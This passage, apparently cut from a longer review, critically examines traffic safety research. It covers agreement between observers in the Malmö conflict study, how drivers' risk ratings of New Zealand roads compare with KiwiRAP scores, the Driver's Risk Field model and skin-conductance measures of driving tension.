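These correlations reflect both missed events and differences in grading, because "not recorded" counts as a score. Grayson and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from detection, and that teams agreed "to a large extent" on the severity of events they had recorded. Their main evidence is that the events a team did not record, out of the 117 selected, were spread across the whole severity scale. If observers had left events out because they seemed trivial, most of the unrecorded events should have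 been mild.

This is good evidence of a detection problem, but it doesn't show that the grades agreed well. Grayson and colleagues give no agreement statistic for events that two teams both graded, but they list grades for the selected events, which allow a rough check. The British and Finnish teams, whose scores correlated best, both graded 67 of these events. They gave the same grade to 38 (57%), compared with about 43% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.24.

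This probably understates how far the two teams agreed. Their grades never differed by more than one, and they did not interpret a grade of 2 in exactly the same way. The selected set also contains few mild events, which makes agreement harder. Still, the correlation between their grades was a little under 0.5, so calling their agreement high seems an overstatement.

### What the severity scale measured

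Among the selected events, the common scale correlated at −0.51 with minimum time to collision and at −0.48 with the minimum distance between the road users. Every event that scored high on the scale had a short time to collision, but so did many that scored low.

Conflicts involving pedestrians generally had the highest severity, and those between cars or lorries had the lowest. Time to collision alone had a correlation of 0.60 with severity in a model that allowed for curved relationships, and adding the type of road user raised this to 0.67.

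Speed correlated weakly with severity, at −0.18 for the road user with right of way and 0.01 for the other. Observers may still have taken speed into account. Pedestrians and cyclists move slowly, but conflicts involving them tended to get high grades, which could hide the effect of speed when all types of conflict are analysed together. Speed and braking mattered more in smaller sets of 54 conflicts between cars and 26 at right angles, but Grayson and colleagues consider these sets too small for firm conclusions.

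The observers also seem to have used more information than their rules called for. No team's scores correlated above 0.41 with the best combination of measured time to collision and post-encroachment time. The Canadian scores were only weakly related to post-encroachment time, even though the Canadian technique was based on it. Grayson and colleagues infer that observers told to use a particular measure will also consider other aspects of the situation.

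### Training and explicit rules

Training for the Swedish technique takes a week. According to Laureshyn and Várhelyi, it includes lectures, practice on video, observation at real junctions and checks that compare observers with one another. Observers need periodic retraining because their skills deteriorate. Laureshyn and Várhelyi cite Lightburn and Howarth (1979) and Hydén (1987) as evidence that people can learn to detect conflicts consistently and to judge speeds and distances.

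Similar rules were not enough to make two teams in the Malmö study agree closely. The Finnish technique came from the Swedish one, yet the Finnish scores correlated less closely with the Swedish scores (0.42) than with the British scores (0.53), which were based on four factors. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much training improved agreement.

Training may matter less for judging how dangerous an event is than for noticing it and estimating speeds in real time. Experts and non-experts agreed strongly about the danger of traffic conflicts in work by Kruysse and Wijlhuizen (1992), according to Yastremska-Kravchenko's Lund University doctoral thesis, *Microscopic behaviour analysis using video recordings* (2025).

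Observers can also agree closely when they use a clear rule that measures the wrong thing. Many early American studies, following Perkins and Harris, counted a conflict whenever a driver's brake lights came on or the driver changed lanes. Two observers can easily agree about brake lights, but drivers also brake when nothing is wrong. Kraay and Oppe therefore argue that, besides checking that observers agree, researchers have to establish which features make a situation dangerous and how much weight each deserves.

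The Swedish rule has a different weakness, because observers using it grade a conflict at the moment someone starts to brake or swerve. Kraay reports three slight collisions during the Malmö fieldwork, one of them between observation periods, and nobody took evasive action in any of them. Yastremska-Kravchenko cites German crash data in which drivers did not brake in at least 30% of car-pedestrian collisions. Observers who followed the Swedish rule exactly could agree perfectly and still leave out events in which a road user never noticed the danger.

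### Do conflicts predict crashes?

Grayson and colleagues compared the conflicts with police crash records, although the Malmö study was not designed for this comparison. Of the two junctions without signals, the faster had 47 crashes from 1978 to 1982 and the slower had 18. All eight teams recorded more conflicts at the faster junction. The slower junction carried slightly more motor vehicles, so ranking the two by traffic volume alone would have put them in the wrong order.

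This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two junctions can be ordered in only two ways and the eight teams watched the same traffic, so their results are not independent. Grayson and colleagues' further claim that conflicts differed between the junctions in roughly the same proportion as crashes is doubtful. The faster junction had 2.6 times as many crashes, but the British team recorded 2.2 times as many conflicts there (225 against 102) and the Swedish team only 1.1 times as many (38 against 34).

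At the junction with signals, all the teams that wrote a safety diagnosis identified left turns across oncoming traffic as the main problem. Only three of the 15 crashes since the signals were installed involved such a turn, although those three included two of the few injury crashes. Seven were rear-end crashes between cars. The German and Canadian teams said the limited observation area had excluded most rear-end conflicts.

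Svensson (1992) tested the Swedish technique on a much larger dataset of several hundred junctions. According to Yastremska-Kravchenko, the conflicts that observers rated as dangerous correlated more strongly with police-reported crashes than conflicts selected by limits on time and speed. This suggests that the observers' overall judgement included useful information beyond the measured time and speed. The final technique does not include the danger rating, but experienced observers often adjust their estimates of time and speed to fit their judgement of the situation.

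Researchers disagree about how well conflicts predict the number of crashes. Laureshyn and Várhelyi write that serious conflicts can be converted into expected crashes "with a reasonable accuracy", but they also call the conversion "not very accurate" in their list of limitations. Yastremska-Kravchenko considers none of the many validation studies truly convincing.

Traffic volume can make crashes and conflicts correlate even if conflicts give no information about the danger of each encounter, because busy junctions tend to have more of both. Johnsson and colleagues (2021) studied cyclists and turning vehicles in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and found that the number of "critical" events closely followed the number of ordinary encounters when they set the limit for post-encroachment time above 2 seconds.

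They also found that low time-to-collision thresholds flagged the events that observers considered severe, but 95% of the flagged events were false alarms, in which the road users had seen each other well in advance and adjusted their speed or path. The comparison was with human judgement, so it does not show how well either measure predicts crashes.

As roads have become safer, observers have also needed more time to record enough conflicts. Laureshyn and Várhelyi cite advice from 2000 that 30 hours of observation at a site was enough, and a 2017 study in which 75 to 80 hours was barely enough.

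### Comparing human judgement with measurements at Lund

In *What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception?* (2022), Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues again examined which measurable quantities correspond to human judgements of danger. The 2025 thesis describes the experiment in detail. The researchers chose 107 filmed encounters, ranging from normal interactions to near-collisions, at junctions with traffic lights in Sweden, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Spain. In each, a cyclist rode straight across on green while a motor vehicle turned across the cyclist's path.

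Eight traffic safety experts and ten non-experts each judged 60 random pairs of clips, choosing the more dangerous clip or saying that the two seemed similar. They could watch the clips as often as they liked. The observers already knew which event to judge, so they did not face the detection problem that had affected the Malmö teams.

Yastremska-Kravchenko reports no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how often they gave each answer. This is a weak test of agreement, since two groups can choose the first clip equally often while disagreeing about individual pairs. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.79 and 0.82. If the 18 observers were the items in that calculation, an alpha of 0.8 would correspond to a single-rater reliability of only about 0.18.

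The researchers then used logistic regression to predict 1,003 of the choices from differences between the clips in measured time, distance, speed and possible collision consequences. They represented closeness mainly by the time until the second of the two road users would reach the point where their paths crossed. On a collision course, this equals time to collision.

For the consequences, the most important measure was how much the cyclist's velocity would change in a crash. If the cyclist and the vehicle moved off together after the impact, this would be

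$$\Delta v_{\text{cyclist}} = \frac{m_{\text{vehicle}}}{m_{\text{vehicle}} + m_{\text{cyclist}}} \times v_{\text{relative}}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{relative}}$ is the speed of one relative to the other. With a 1,500 kg car, a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together, and a relative speed of 20 km/h, the cyclist's velocity would change by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. Speed and type of road user therefore both affect this measure, which may help to explain why type mattered more than speed alone in Malmö.

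The best model covered 873 comparisons in which someone took evasive action in both clips. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92. If a comparison in which observers chose the second clip is paired with one in which they chose the first, the model gives the second clip a higher predicted chance of being chosen in the former 92% of the time. This figure is not the percentage of individual choices the model predicts correctly.

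Time alone gave an area under the curve of 0.84, and adding the cyclist's change in velocity raised it to 0.88. This small increase understates how much the consequences mattered, because time entered the model first. In the final model, the standardised coefficients were similar in size, at −0.83 for time and 0.88 for the change in velocity.

Measurements from the start of the evasive action were also more useful than those from the moments when the road users were closest. A model using only the later measurements had an area of 0.87 on the same comparisons. This fits the Swedish choice to grade a conflict at the start of the evasive action, and earlier findings by Kruysse and Wijlhuizen that people tend to form their opinion of a conflict at about that time. None of the final models included post-encroachment time.

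The best model performed about equally well on a random fifth of the comparisons that the researchers had held back. However, each clip appeared in about 19 comparisons on average, so most of the clips in this test would also have appeared in the training data. The model has not been tested on judgements of new encounters, or of conflicts involving pedestrians or two cars.

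## Drivers' ratings of New Zealand roads compared with engineering risk scores

Watching for conflicts takes trained observers many hours at each junction, so it is impractical for a whole road network. Engineers also estimate a stretch of road's risk from its design, which gives researchers a figure to compare with drivers' ratings even where nobody has crashed. Charlton and colleagues made this comparison for rural highways in New Zealand.

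### How the road score works

The New Zealand Road Assessment Programme, KiwiRAP, gives each 100 metres of rural state highway a Road Protection Score, with higher scores meaning more risk. According to KiwiRAP's *How Safe Are Our Roads?* (2010), analysts review video of the road and record features such as lane width, sealed shoulder width, and how close poles and ditches are. They add data on curves, gradients and traffic volume. The score covers run-off-road, head-on and intersection crashes, which together account for over 80% of fatal and serious crashes on the country's rural roads.

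The score models risk without using a road's crash history, so it can identify a dangerous place before anyone is hurt there, but it can also be wrong. KiwiRAP checks it by converting scores into star ratings and comparing these with injury crashes per kilometre driven. Crash rates differ most between two-star and three-star roads. RoadSafe's *Crash rate* (2011) describes a review of 11 such comparisons, some of which found crash-rate reductions of a third to a half, notably between those two ratings. These are averages over many kilometres, so they are little help in judging whether the score for a particular 100 metres is right.

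### Seventy-seven places on film

Charlton and colleagues' 69 participants sat in a complete car facing a large screen and watched 36 clips of 45 seconds each, filmed by an experienced driver at the speed limit, usually 100 km/h. They turned the steering wheel as if they were driving, and used a thumbwheel to move a pointer between "Safe" (1) and "Unsafe" (10). The researchers analysed the ratings at 77 points. They chose 35 in advance for particular road features, 22 because ratings there were high or changed sharply, and 20 intersections because their road scores were high.

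Drivers' average risk ratings ranged from 1.9 to 6.7. These ratings correlated with the engineering risk scores at only 0.08 across all 77 places, but at 0.77 when intersections were excluded.

*Reading the Risk of New Zealand Roads* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2013), a fuller account of the study, shows why the intersections made so much difference. The ten places with the highest road scores were all intersections, but participants rated them about the same as ten places with middling scores. Across the other 57 places, ratings rose with road scores, but the intersections' medium ratings flattened the line through all the points.

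Neither correlation describes the whole highway network. Intersections made up 26% of the places analysed, whereas KiwiRAP counts about one every two kilometres, equivalent to 5% of 100-metre sections. A more typical sample would probably have given a correlation well above 0.08. The correlation of 0.77 may be too high, because choosing places for their high ratings increases the spread of the ratings.

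Drivers also may not underestimate the danger of intersections. The researchers filmed when there was little traffic and excluded points where other road users appeared. The road score accounts for traffic volume on the side road, which participants could not know. Someone who gives an empty intersection a 3 may be judging the film correctly even if the real intersection deserves a 6. The score itself may also be inaccurate. Turner and Gardener, in *Rural Intersection Risk Assessment Tool*, consider KiwiRAP not particularly good at assessing rural intersections and propose a separate tool for them.

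Charlton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that intersections make no extra demands on a driver's control of the car and so do not feel risky. This fits Fuller's theory that felt risk rises with the difficulty of driving, but they did not ask participants about difficulty.

### What drivers over-rated and under-rated

The ratings and the road score have different units, so a rating of 5 can't be judged too high on its own. Charlton and colleagues therefore fitted a line through the 57 places without intersections, and called a place over-rated or under-rated if it fell outside the 95% confidence limits around the line. This method can't detect a general bias, because if people underestimated every road by 2 points, the whole line would be 2 points lower.

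The places where drivers over-rated the risk had narrow lanes, curves or wire rope barriers, which are a safety feature. Of the 17 places where they under-rated it, 13 had narrow shoulders, ditches or poles close to the road.

The researchers also tried to predict the ratings at all 77 places from the 13 components of the road score. Curvature alone explained 53% of the variation. Adding lane width, shoulder width, gradient and whether a barrier separated oncoming traffic raised this to 79%. The ratings therefore followed the design of the road closely, even at places where they disagreed with the score. They disagreed because people gave the features different weights. Charlton and colleagues write that participants did not consider narrow shoulders, but shoulder width was one of the five predictors. Participants more likely gave shoulders less weight than the score does.

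Poles and ditches may have had little effect on drivers' ratings because they make a crash worse without making it more likely. A driver who interprets "unsafe" as the chance of crashing has little reason to rate a road as less safe because of a pole, whereas the engineering risk score includes the harm the pole could cause.

People seem to underestimate how much harm a crash would cause. In 2007, the New Zealand Automobile Association asked its members to imagine losing control of a car at 70 km/h. According to KiwiRAP, 75% thought that a cliff or steep bank would probably or almost certainly lead to death or injury, but few recognised the danger of trees and deep ditches.

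Charlton and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten other participants to find out whether people look at these hazards. They examined several stretches of about 2.5 seconds in which a roadside object moved from near the centre of the screen towards the edge. On average, participants' gaze did not follow the poles, and nobody looked directly at the ditch. Participants did look at a curve warning sign, so they were not ignoring the roadside altogether.

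This supports the idea that poles and ditches attract little attention, but the test was small. The sign is meant to attract attention, and the car was going more slowly in that clip, which gave people longer to look. They could also have noticed a pole without looking straight at it. A third experiment provides better evidence. In it, 14 people drove some of the same roads and explained their ratings afterwards, and none mentioned poles or ditches.

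### Repeating a rating and agreeing with other people

Charlton and colleagues showed some scenes more than once to check whether the ratings were consistent. Cronbach's alpha was 0.90 and 0.89 for two stretches of road that each appeared in two clips, and 0.93 for a photograph shown three times. The researchers call the ratings "extremely reliable", but these figures only show that people repeat their own ratings.

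A high alpha here requires lasting differences between people, such as differences in leniency, so that those who rated a scene higher than others did the first time also rated it higher the next time. If half of the participants gave a scene 2 at every viewing and the other half gave it 8, alpha would be 1, although the two halves completely disagreed. If everyone felt that a scene was about a 3 and their ratings varied only at random, alpha would be close to 0.

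Alpha also rises with the number of viewings. Alphas of 0.90 from two viewings and 0.93 from three both correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.8 between any two viewings. All the repeated scenes had average ratings between 2 and about 3, so these results may not apply to more frightening scenes.

In *Caution profile and driving record of undergraduate males*, Pelz and Krupat (1974) had a better reason to use alpha, because they wanted to measure differences between people. They had 60 students use their apprehension meter during a five-minute film with six hazards. Students with a safe driving record were more cautious between hazards, reacted earlier and more gradually, and stayed alert for longer. An index of caution had an alpha of 0.85 across the hazards and correctly classified 77% of the students as having a safe record or not. That percentage may be too high if they tested the index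 on the same students they had used to develop it.

Charlton and colleagues report no statistic for agreement between raters, but their standard deviations allow a rough estimate. The average ratings of 20 places in the videos had a standard deviation of 1.15. The standard deviation between people was 0.9 for the lowest-rated place and 2.6 for the highest-rated. If 1.4 to 1.8 is typical, reliability would be about 0.3 to 0.4 for a single rater and about 0.97 for the mean of 69 raters.

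Comparing the eye-tracking group with the simulator group checks the averages more directly. Their mean ratings correlated at 0.78 for the 20 places on video and at 0.95 for 24 photographs. The lower correlation for video is unsurprising, since only nine people in the eye-tracking group had usable video ratings.

### Photographs, video and eye movements

After the videos, the simulator participants rated photographs, 12 of which showed places from the videos. Photograph and video ratings of these 12 places correlated at 0.93. The photographs received slightly higher ratings on average (3.7 against 3.5), mainly because of a bridge and a hill crest.

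The same people gave both sets of ratings, so they could have remembered their earlier answers. This probably had only a small effect, because participants recognised 70% of the photographs from the video but also wrongly reported recognising about half of the new ones.

A correlation this high suggests that photographs work well for judging the design of a road. The clips contained too little traffic to tell whether photographs also work for judging traffic. A photograph shows most of what makes a curve dangerous, but not most of what makes a braking car dangerous.

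The eye-tracking group's average ratings also correlated with several eye measures across the 20 clips. The table shows the correlation for each measure.

| Eye measure | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|
| Number of saccades (rapid eye movements) | 0.74 |
| Pupil size | 0.53 |
| Number of blinks | −0.53 |
| Total time with eyes closed in blinks | −0.55 |

Saccades, pupil size and blinking could eventually supplement ratings, but they may reflect something other than felt danger. Winding roads give people more to look at and also receive higher ratings, which could explain the link between saccades and ratings. Charlton and colleagues note that preparing to move the eyes may change pupil size. When they compared high-rated and low-rated moments within the clips for eight people, the difference in blinking was not statistically significant.

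### Comparing ratings with crashes

A road score can agree with drivers' ratings simply because both depend on the same visible features. Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos (1994), in *Subjective and objective evaluation*, compared drivers' spoken ratings with scores from a German road design guide and found a rank correlation of 0.78. They used only five curves, each driven in both directions. Charlton and colleagues report that two of these curves were reputed to be accident black spots, and that ratings and scores differed most at one of them.

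Watts and Quimby (1980), in *Aspects of Road Layout That Affect Drivers' Perception and Risk Taking*, used crash records instead. Sixty members of the public drove their own cars twice around a 16-mile route in southern England. At 45 places they rated aloud the chance of a near miss, from 0 ("no chance of a near miss") to 10 (a good chance of one). A near miss meant somebody had to brake or swerve severely. Watts and Quimby analysed only the ratings from the second lap and compared them with daytime injury crashes per 100 million vehicles over four years.

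The rank correlation between ratings and crash rates was 0.37. Disagreement between the drivers can't explain the low value. Watts and Quimby report a coefficient of concordance of 0.34, so the rankings of two drivers correlated at 0.33 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the combined ranking of 60 such drivers has a reliability of about 0.97.

The crash rates were much less reliable. No place had more than eight crashes in the four years, and 15 of the 45 had none. A single crash gave one quiet hill crest the seventh-highest crash rate on the route, when it would otherwise have tied for the lowest. If the crash rates had a reliability of 0.3, which is only a guess, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about 0.69.

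KiwiRAP's own crash maps avoid such small numbers by dividing the highways into links long enough to have had at least 20 fatal or serious crashes in five years (Newsome, 2025, *Have New Zealand's Highest Risk Highways Improved?*). The maps also show that "objective risk" depends on whether crashes are divided by the length of the road or the distance driven on it. From 2002 to 2006, the highway from Auckland to Takanini had many serious crashes per kilometre of road but few per kilometre driven, because it was so busy. The second measure is closer to the danger that an individual driver faces.

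Charlton and colleagues mistakenly write that Watts and Quimby found no crash history at the five places drivers rated most dangerous. The places without crashes were the five most over-rated ones, where the drivers' ranking was furthest above the crash ranking. In Watts and Quimby's table, four of the five places rated most dangerous were among the ten with the highest crash rates. Drivers gave the highest danger rating to a T-junction with poor visibility, which had the third-highest crash rate.

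The lack of crashes at the over-rated places is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Watts and Quimby chose these places for their high ratings compared with their crash rates. The largest gaps between ratings and crash rates were likely to be at places with no crashes.

### Accurate drivers can make the correlation worse

Watts and Quimby suggest that the over-rated places may have had no crashes because drivers took more care there. If so, crash records are a poor test of perceived risk, because drivers' perceptions affect how many crashes happen. An invented example with four bends, using crash rates per 100 million vehicles, shows how large this effect could be.

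| Bend | Crash rate if nobody slowed down | Drivers' rating | Crash rate as people actually drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sharp | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Sharp, but hidden by a hill | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Drivers judge the danger of the first three bends perfectly and slow down just enough to make them equally safe, but they don't notice the fourth until it is too late. Their ratings correlate at 0.47 with the danger of the bends themselves and at −0.47 with the crash record. Anyone who compared the ratings only with the crash record would conclude that the drivers' perceptions were misleading, although they were right about three of the four bends.

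Some evidence suggests that drivers respond in this way. Starkey and Charlton cite their own 2016 study, in which people tended to drive more slowly on roads they had rated as riskier. The AA Research Foundation has also asked whether making hazardous roads look riskier would make people drive more safely. If that worked, the treated roads would have higher risk ratings and fewer crashes, which would lower the correlation between ratings and crashes.

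Drivers don't always slow down enough for the distance they can see ahead. At 16 places, Watts and Quimby calculated the safety margin, which is the difference between how far ahead drivers could see and how far they would need to stop. Drivers generally gave higher risk ratings to places with smaller margins, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The ratings matched the safety margin much better than they matched crashes.

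At a left-hand bend beside a tall hedge, drivers' stopping distance was on average 21 metres longer than the distance they could see. They rated the bend's risk fairly high, but nearly all of them still drove too fast to stop in time. Drivers most overrated the risk at a humpback bridge, which had no crashes even though nearly half of them had a negative safety margin there. Care alone therefore doesn't explain the absence of crashes. Only about 97 vehicles an hour used the bridge, so luck is a plausible explanation.

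A curve's road score, unlike its crash count, doesn't fall when drivers slow down for it. However, engineers estimate the danger of each road feature partly from crashes on roads where drivers already slow down for curves, so the score may understate the danger of taking a curve at full speed. Some of drivers' apparent over-rating of curves could be because they correctly recognise why they need to slow down.

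### How being in control affects ratings

The same problem occurs when people rate a road while driving it, because they can make it safer by slowing down. In Charlton and colleagues' third experiment, the people who drove rated 13 places 3.4 on average, while the simulator group rated them 4.0. The groups' ratings correlated at 0.79, so they largely agreed on which places were more dangerous.

Starkey and Charlton later compared drivers, passengers and video observers using the same 13 places. Most of the drivers may also have taken part in the earlier experiment, since the car and route were the same and the average ages were almost identical. If so, their low ratings do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

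The lower ratings from drivers came mainly from easy stretches of road. Ratings from drivers, passengers and video observers differed significantly at only four places, all of them straight with a clear view ahead. The video observers gave similar ratings to easy roads and to those with curves, hills or poor visibility, while the drivers and passengers rated the difficult roads higher. Starkey and Charlton suggest that video may not convey what a road feels like.

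No group's ratings matched the road score closely. The correlation was 0.53 for observers, 0.37 for passengers and 0.28 for drivers. With only 13 places, none of these correlations is statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

An early summary of the comparison, *Drivers' perceptions of risk on rural New Zealand roads* (2014), suggests that people may significantly underestimate risk while driving. When people expect better outcomes merely because they are in charge, psychologists call it an illusion of control. However, the drivers really were in control and could slow down whenever they felt uneasy, whereas the passengers and observers had to accept the speed a research assistant had chosen. If the drivers went more slowly, they may have been right to give lower ratings. Starkey and Charlton did not record the drivers' speeds at the 13 places,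 so their results can't show whether the drivers were overconfident or correctly judged that their drive was safer.

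## Ratings, steering and skin conductance as measures of the same danger

In *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) made obstacles appear in front of people in a driving simulator. Unlike Starkey and Charlton, they recorded what drivers did as well as what they said. They used the results to develop the Driver's Risk Field, a way of calculating perceived risk from the road ahead.

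### Seventy-seven places for an obstacle

Eight people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a straight, empty road at a fixed 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In each trial, an obstacle 25 centimetres wide suddenly appeared at one of seven distances, from 25 to 175 metres ahead, and one of 11 sideways positions. Each driver completed 308 trials, meeting each of the 77 combinations four times. Only the seven combinations on the centre line put the obstacle in the car's path, but nobody told the drivers they could ignore the other 70.

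As soon as they saw the obstacle, drivers said a number for how much steering they felt was necessary at that moment. Zero meant none, and there was no upper limit, so one driver's answers ranged from 0 to 4 and another's from 0 to 100. The behavioural measure was the largest steering angle in the first second, and angles under 2 degrees counted as no steering.

Across the 77 positions, a driver's answers and steering angles correlated at 0.86 on average. Both were highest for obstacles close and straight ahead. All eight drivers also responded to some obstacles the car would have missed.

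The drivers never rated danger, so this isn't quite a correlation between perceived risk and behaviour. Kolekar and colleagues assumed that people steer in proportion to the risk they perceive. That is plausible when the obstacles are identical and the speed is fixed, but the experiment did not test it. Drivers also gave their numbers and steered almost simultaneously, so someone who had just said a high number may have steered harder to match it.

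Drivers' reports did not always match their steering. One driver reported a need to steer at 30 of the 77 positions but did not steer in the first second. In some of these cases, the driver may have steered later, or too slightly to be counted.

### From steering to a risk field

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) then reinterpreted the results in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. They describe the spoken numbers as self-reported risk levels, although the question was about steering. They also take a strong response to an obstacle as a sign that the driver believes the car could reach the obstacle's position within the next few seconds, although nobody had asked the drivers where they thought the car might go.

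The model divides the road ahead into small cells. Perceived risk is the belief that the car will be in a cell, multiplied by the cost of being there and added up over all the cells:

$$\text{perceived risk} = \sum_{x,y} b(x,y) \times C(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the distance ahead, $y$ is the distance to the side, $b$ is the belief and $C$ is the cost. On a straight road,

$$b(x,y) = p\,(x - vt)^2 \, \exp\!\left(\frac{-y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = mx + w$$

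where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. Belief falls to zero at the distance $vt$, so the field gets longer as the car speeds up. To each side it falls off in a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which starts at a quarter of the car's width ($w$) and grows with distance at a rate $m$. The constant $p$ sets the overall height. In a curve, the field bends along the car's predicted path and gets wider as the driver turns the wheel further.

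For most drivers in the experiment, the field also widened close to the car, giving it an hourglass shape. Kolekar and colleagues thought this happened because the drivers were startled, and left the widening out of the model.

As an example, suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second in the middle of a lane 3 metres wide, with a grass verge on the right. A parked car sticks out into the lane from the left, 45 metres ahead. Kolekar and colleagues' fitted values were $p$ = 0.0064, $t$ = 3.5 seconds, $m$ = 0.001 and $w$ = 0.5 metres, so the field reaches 70 metres ahead. Five cells are enough to show how the sum works:

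| Cell | Belief | Cost | Belief × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre, 20 m ahead | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane centre, 45 m ahead | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Verge, 1.5 m to the right, 20 m ahead | 0.250 | 500 | 125 |
| Verge, 1.5 m to the right, 45 m ahead | 0.091 | 500 | 45 |
| Parked car, 1 m to the left, 45 m ahead | 0.743 | 2,500 | 1,858 |

The total is about 2,030, nearly all of it from the parked car. If the driver moves 25 centimetres to the right, it falls to about 1,310, even though the verge is now closer. If the driver stays in the middle but slows to 15 metres per second, it falls to about 220, because the field then barely reaches the parked car. (The beliefs are weights, not true probabilities, since some are far above 1.)

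Kolekar and colleagues used this risk to control a simulated driver with a desired speed and a risk threshold. Below the threshold, the driver follows the road and speeds up to the desired speed. Above it, the driver first looks for a steering angle that would bring the risk back under the threshold, and slows down only if there is none. The model implements Näätänen and Summala's theory that drivers react to risk only when it exceeds a limit.

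### What the model reproduced

Kolekar and colleagues fitted the model to one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times after being told to drive faster. They used data from part of the track to estimate the shape of the field, the threshold, the strength of the speed control and the cost of hitting a car. They assumed a cost of 0 for the driver's own lane and 500 for the area outside the lane boundary.

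They then simulated seven kinds of situation and compared the results with published studies of other drivers.

| Situation | What the simulated driver did, as in published studies |
|---|---|
| Curves | Cut corners less and drove faster when the curve was gentler |
| Lane width | Drove faster and wandered more in wider lanes |
| Car parked partly on the road | Moved away from it and slowed down |
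| Cars parked beside the road | Moved away if they were on one side, and drove more slowly if they were on both |
| Following another car | Kept nearly the same time gap at different speeds, and braked harder after a faster approach |
| Overtaking | Took more distance to pass a faster car, and started at a longer time to collision |
| Oncoming traffic | Moved away from it and slowed down |

One formula covering this many situations is impressive, but Kolekar and colleagues compared only trends. Their simulated driver kept a longer following gap than average drivers in the on-road study they used for comparison. Some of the behaviour also comes directly from how they designed the field, which can widen more on the outside of a curve than on the inside. Without this, they say, the simulated driver would never cut corners. They had also fitted the amount of widening to a person driving through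 curves.

The model has clear failures too. After overtaking, the simulated driver does not return fully to the original lane, because the model assigns a very low penalty to an empty oncoming lane. At a junction, the simulated driver would speed up, because the model treats the extra tarmac as extra safe space.

The seven comparisons showed that a quantity called perceived risk could produce realistic driving. None of them involved ratings, and they did not establish whether anyone perceives that quantity.

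### Test drivers in an automated Nissan

*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this question on a test track in Japan. Eight male Nissan test drivers drove five laps themselves and, on another day, sat in the driver's seat for 12 automated laps. The track had nine sectors with curves, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two with right-angled junctions.

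For the manual laps, the researchers calculated how much risk each driver had avoided by steering and by slowing down. The risk avoided by steering correlated with the steering angle at 0.69 on average (0.62 to 0.75 for individual drivers), and the risk avoided by slowing down correlated with the reduction in speed at 0.64 (0.52 to 0.77). These results are fairly consistent, considering that the calculation used the same parameters for all eight drivers, estimated from another test driver's laps. But the eight were trained professionals in the same car on the same track, so ordinary drivers would probably differ more.

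During the automated laps, drivers had to be ready to take over, so Nissan's safety rules did not allow them to hold a rating device. They commented aloud instead of rating risk on a numerical scale. The researchers coded a sector as risky if the driver complained of danger or discomfort or took control. Silence counted as not risky. The coding took some interpretation, since the word "close" appears in comments coded as risky and in those coded as not risky.

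The researchers then grouped sectors by their highest calculated risk and worked out what proportion of each group was risky. A curve fitted to these proportions gave an r² of 0.98 for the bends and 0.59 for the parked van.

The 0.98 is based on 14 averages, calculated from 855 passes through the bends, so it does not mean that the model could almost perfectly predict when a driver would object. If drivers object to half the sectors in a group, the average can lie exactly on the curve even though the model can't predict which half. Kolekar and colleagues don't give correlations for each driver in the automated laps, so the study doesn't show how much the drivers differed in what they found risky.

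The calculated risk was always low at the junctions, but five of the eight drivers still complained or took over there when it was at its lowest. This fits the model's known weakness at junctions, though Kolekar and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

De Winter co-wrote this study but later, with colleagues, included it among those that had given little thought to reliability. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) has since compared the field model with others on two sets of ratings. It found that its own model, based on how hard a collision would be to avoid, generally did better.

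### Skin conductance on real roads

Kolekar and colleagues decided against recording bodily signals on the test track because they considered such signals unreliable in a moving car. Taylor (1964) had measured the galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity as the sweat glands become active, in 20 drivers on public roads across two studies. According to Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers' speed?*, 12 people in one of these studies each drove 100 km near London on roads that Taylor had divided into 40 sections, from shopping streets to fast country roads.

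Skin response per minute was about the same on all 40 road sections, although the slow shopping streets had far more recorded crashes per kilometre than the fast country roads. Its correlation with average speed was only −0.04. Taylor concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep their level of tension constant. Wilde later used this finding to support risk homeostasis theory.

If drivers have skin conductance responses at a constant rate per minute, they have more responses per kilometre on slower roads. A driver with six responses a minute has 18 per kilometre at 20 km/h, when a kilometre takes three minutes, and 4.5 at 80 km/h, when it takes 45 seconds. In Taylor's study, the slow roads also had the most crashes per kilometre. Any signal with a constant rate per minute would give the same result, even if it were unrelated to danger, so the result does not show that skin conductance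 reflects objective risk. Taylor recognised the problem and conceded that the rate might be constant "because it has nothing to do with the risk of driving".

Some of Taylor's other findings make that unlikely. Responses were more frequent on sections with junctions than on adjacent sections, and they increased when drivers squeezed between moving vehicles. Drivers who had held a licence longer responded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85, although the sample was small.

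Melman and colleagues used a simulator to test whether skin conductance measures tension. If it does, it should rise in narrow lanes when drivers can't slow down. The 24 participants drove between cones in lanes of four widths, at fixed speeds of 90 and 130 km/h and at a speed of their choice. The table shows averages for the narrowest and widest lanes.

| Measure | Fixed speed, 2.0 m lane | Fixed speed, 3.6 m lane | Chosen speed, 2.0 m lane | Chosen speed, 3.6 m lane |
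|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 130 | 130 | 92 | 148 |
| Reported effort (0–10) | 7.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 79 | 77 | 80 | 79 |
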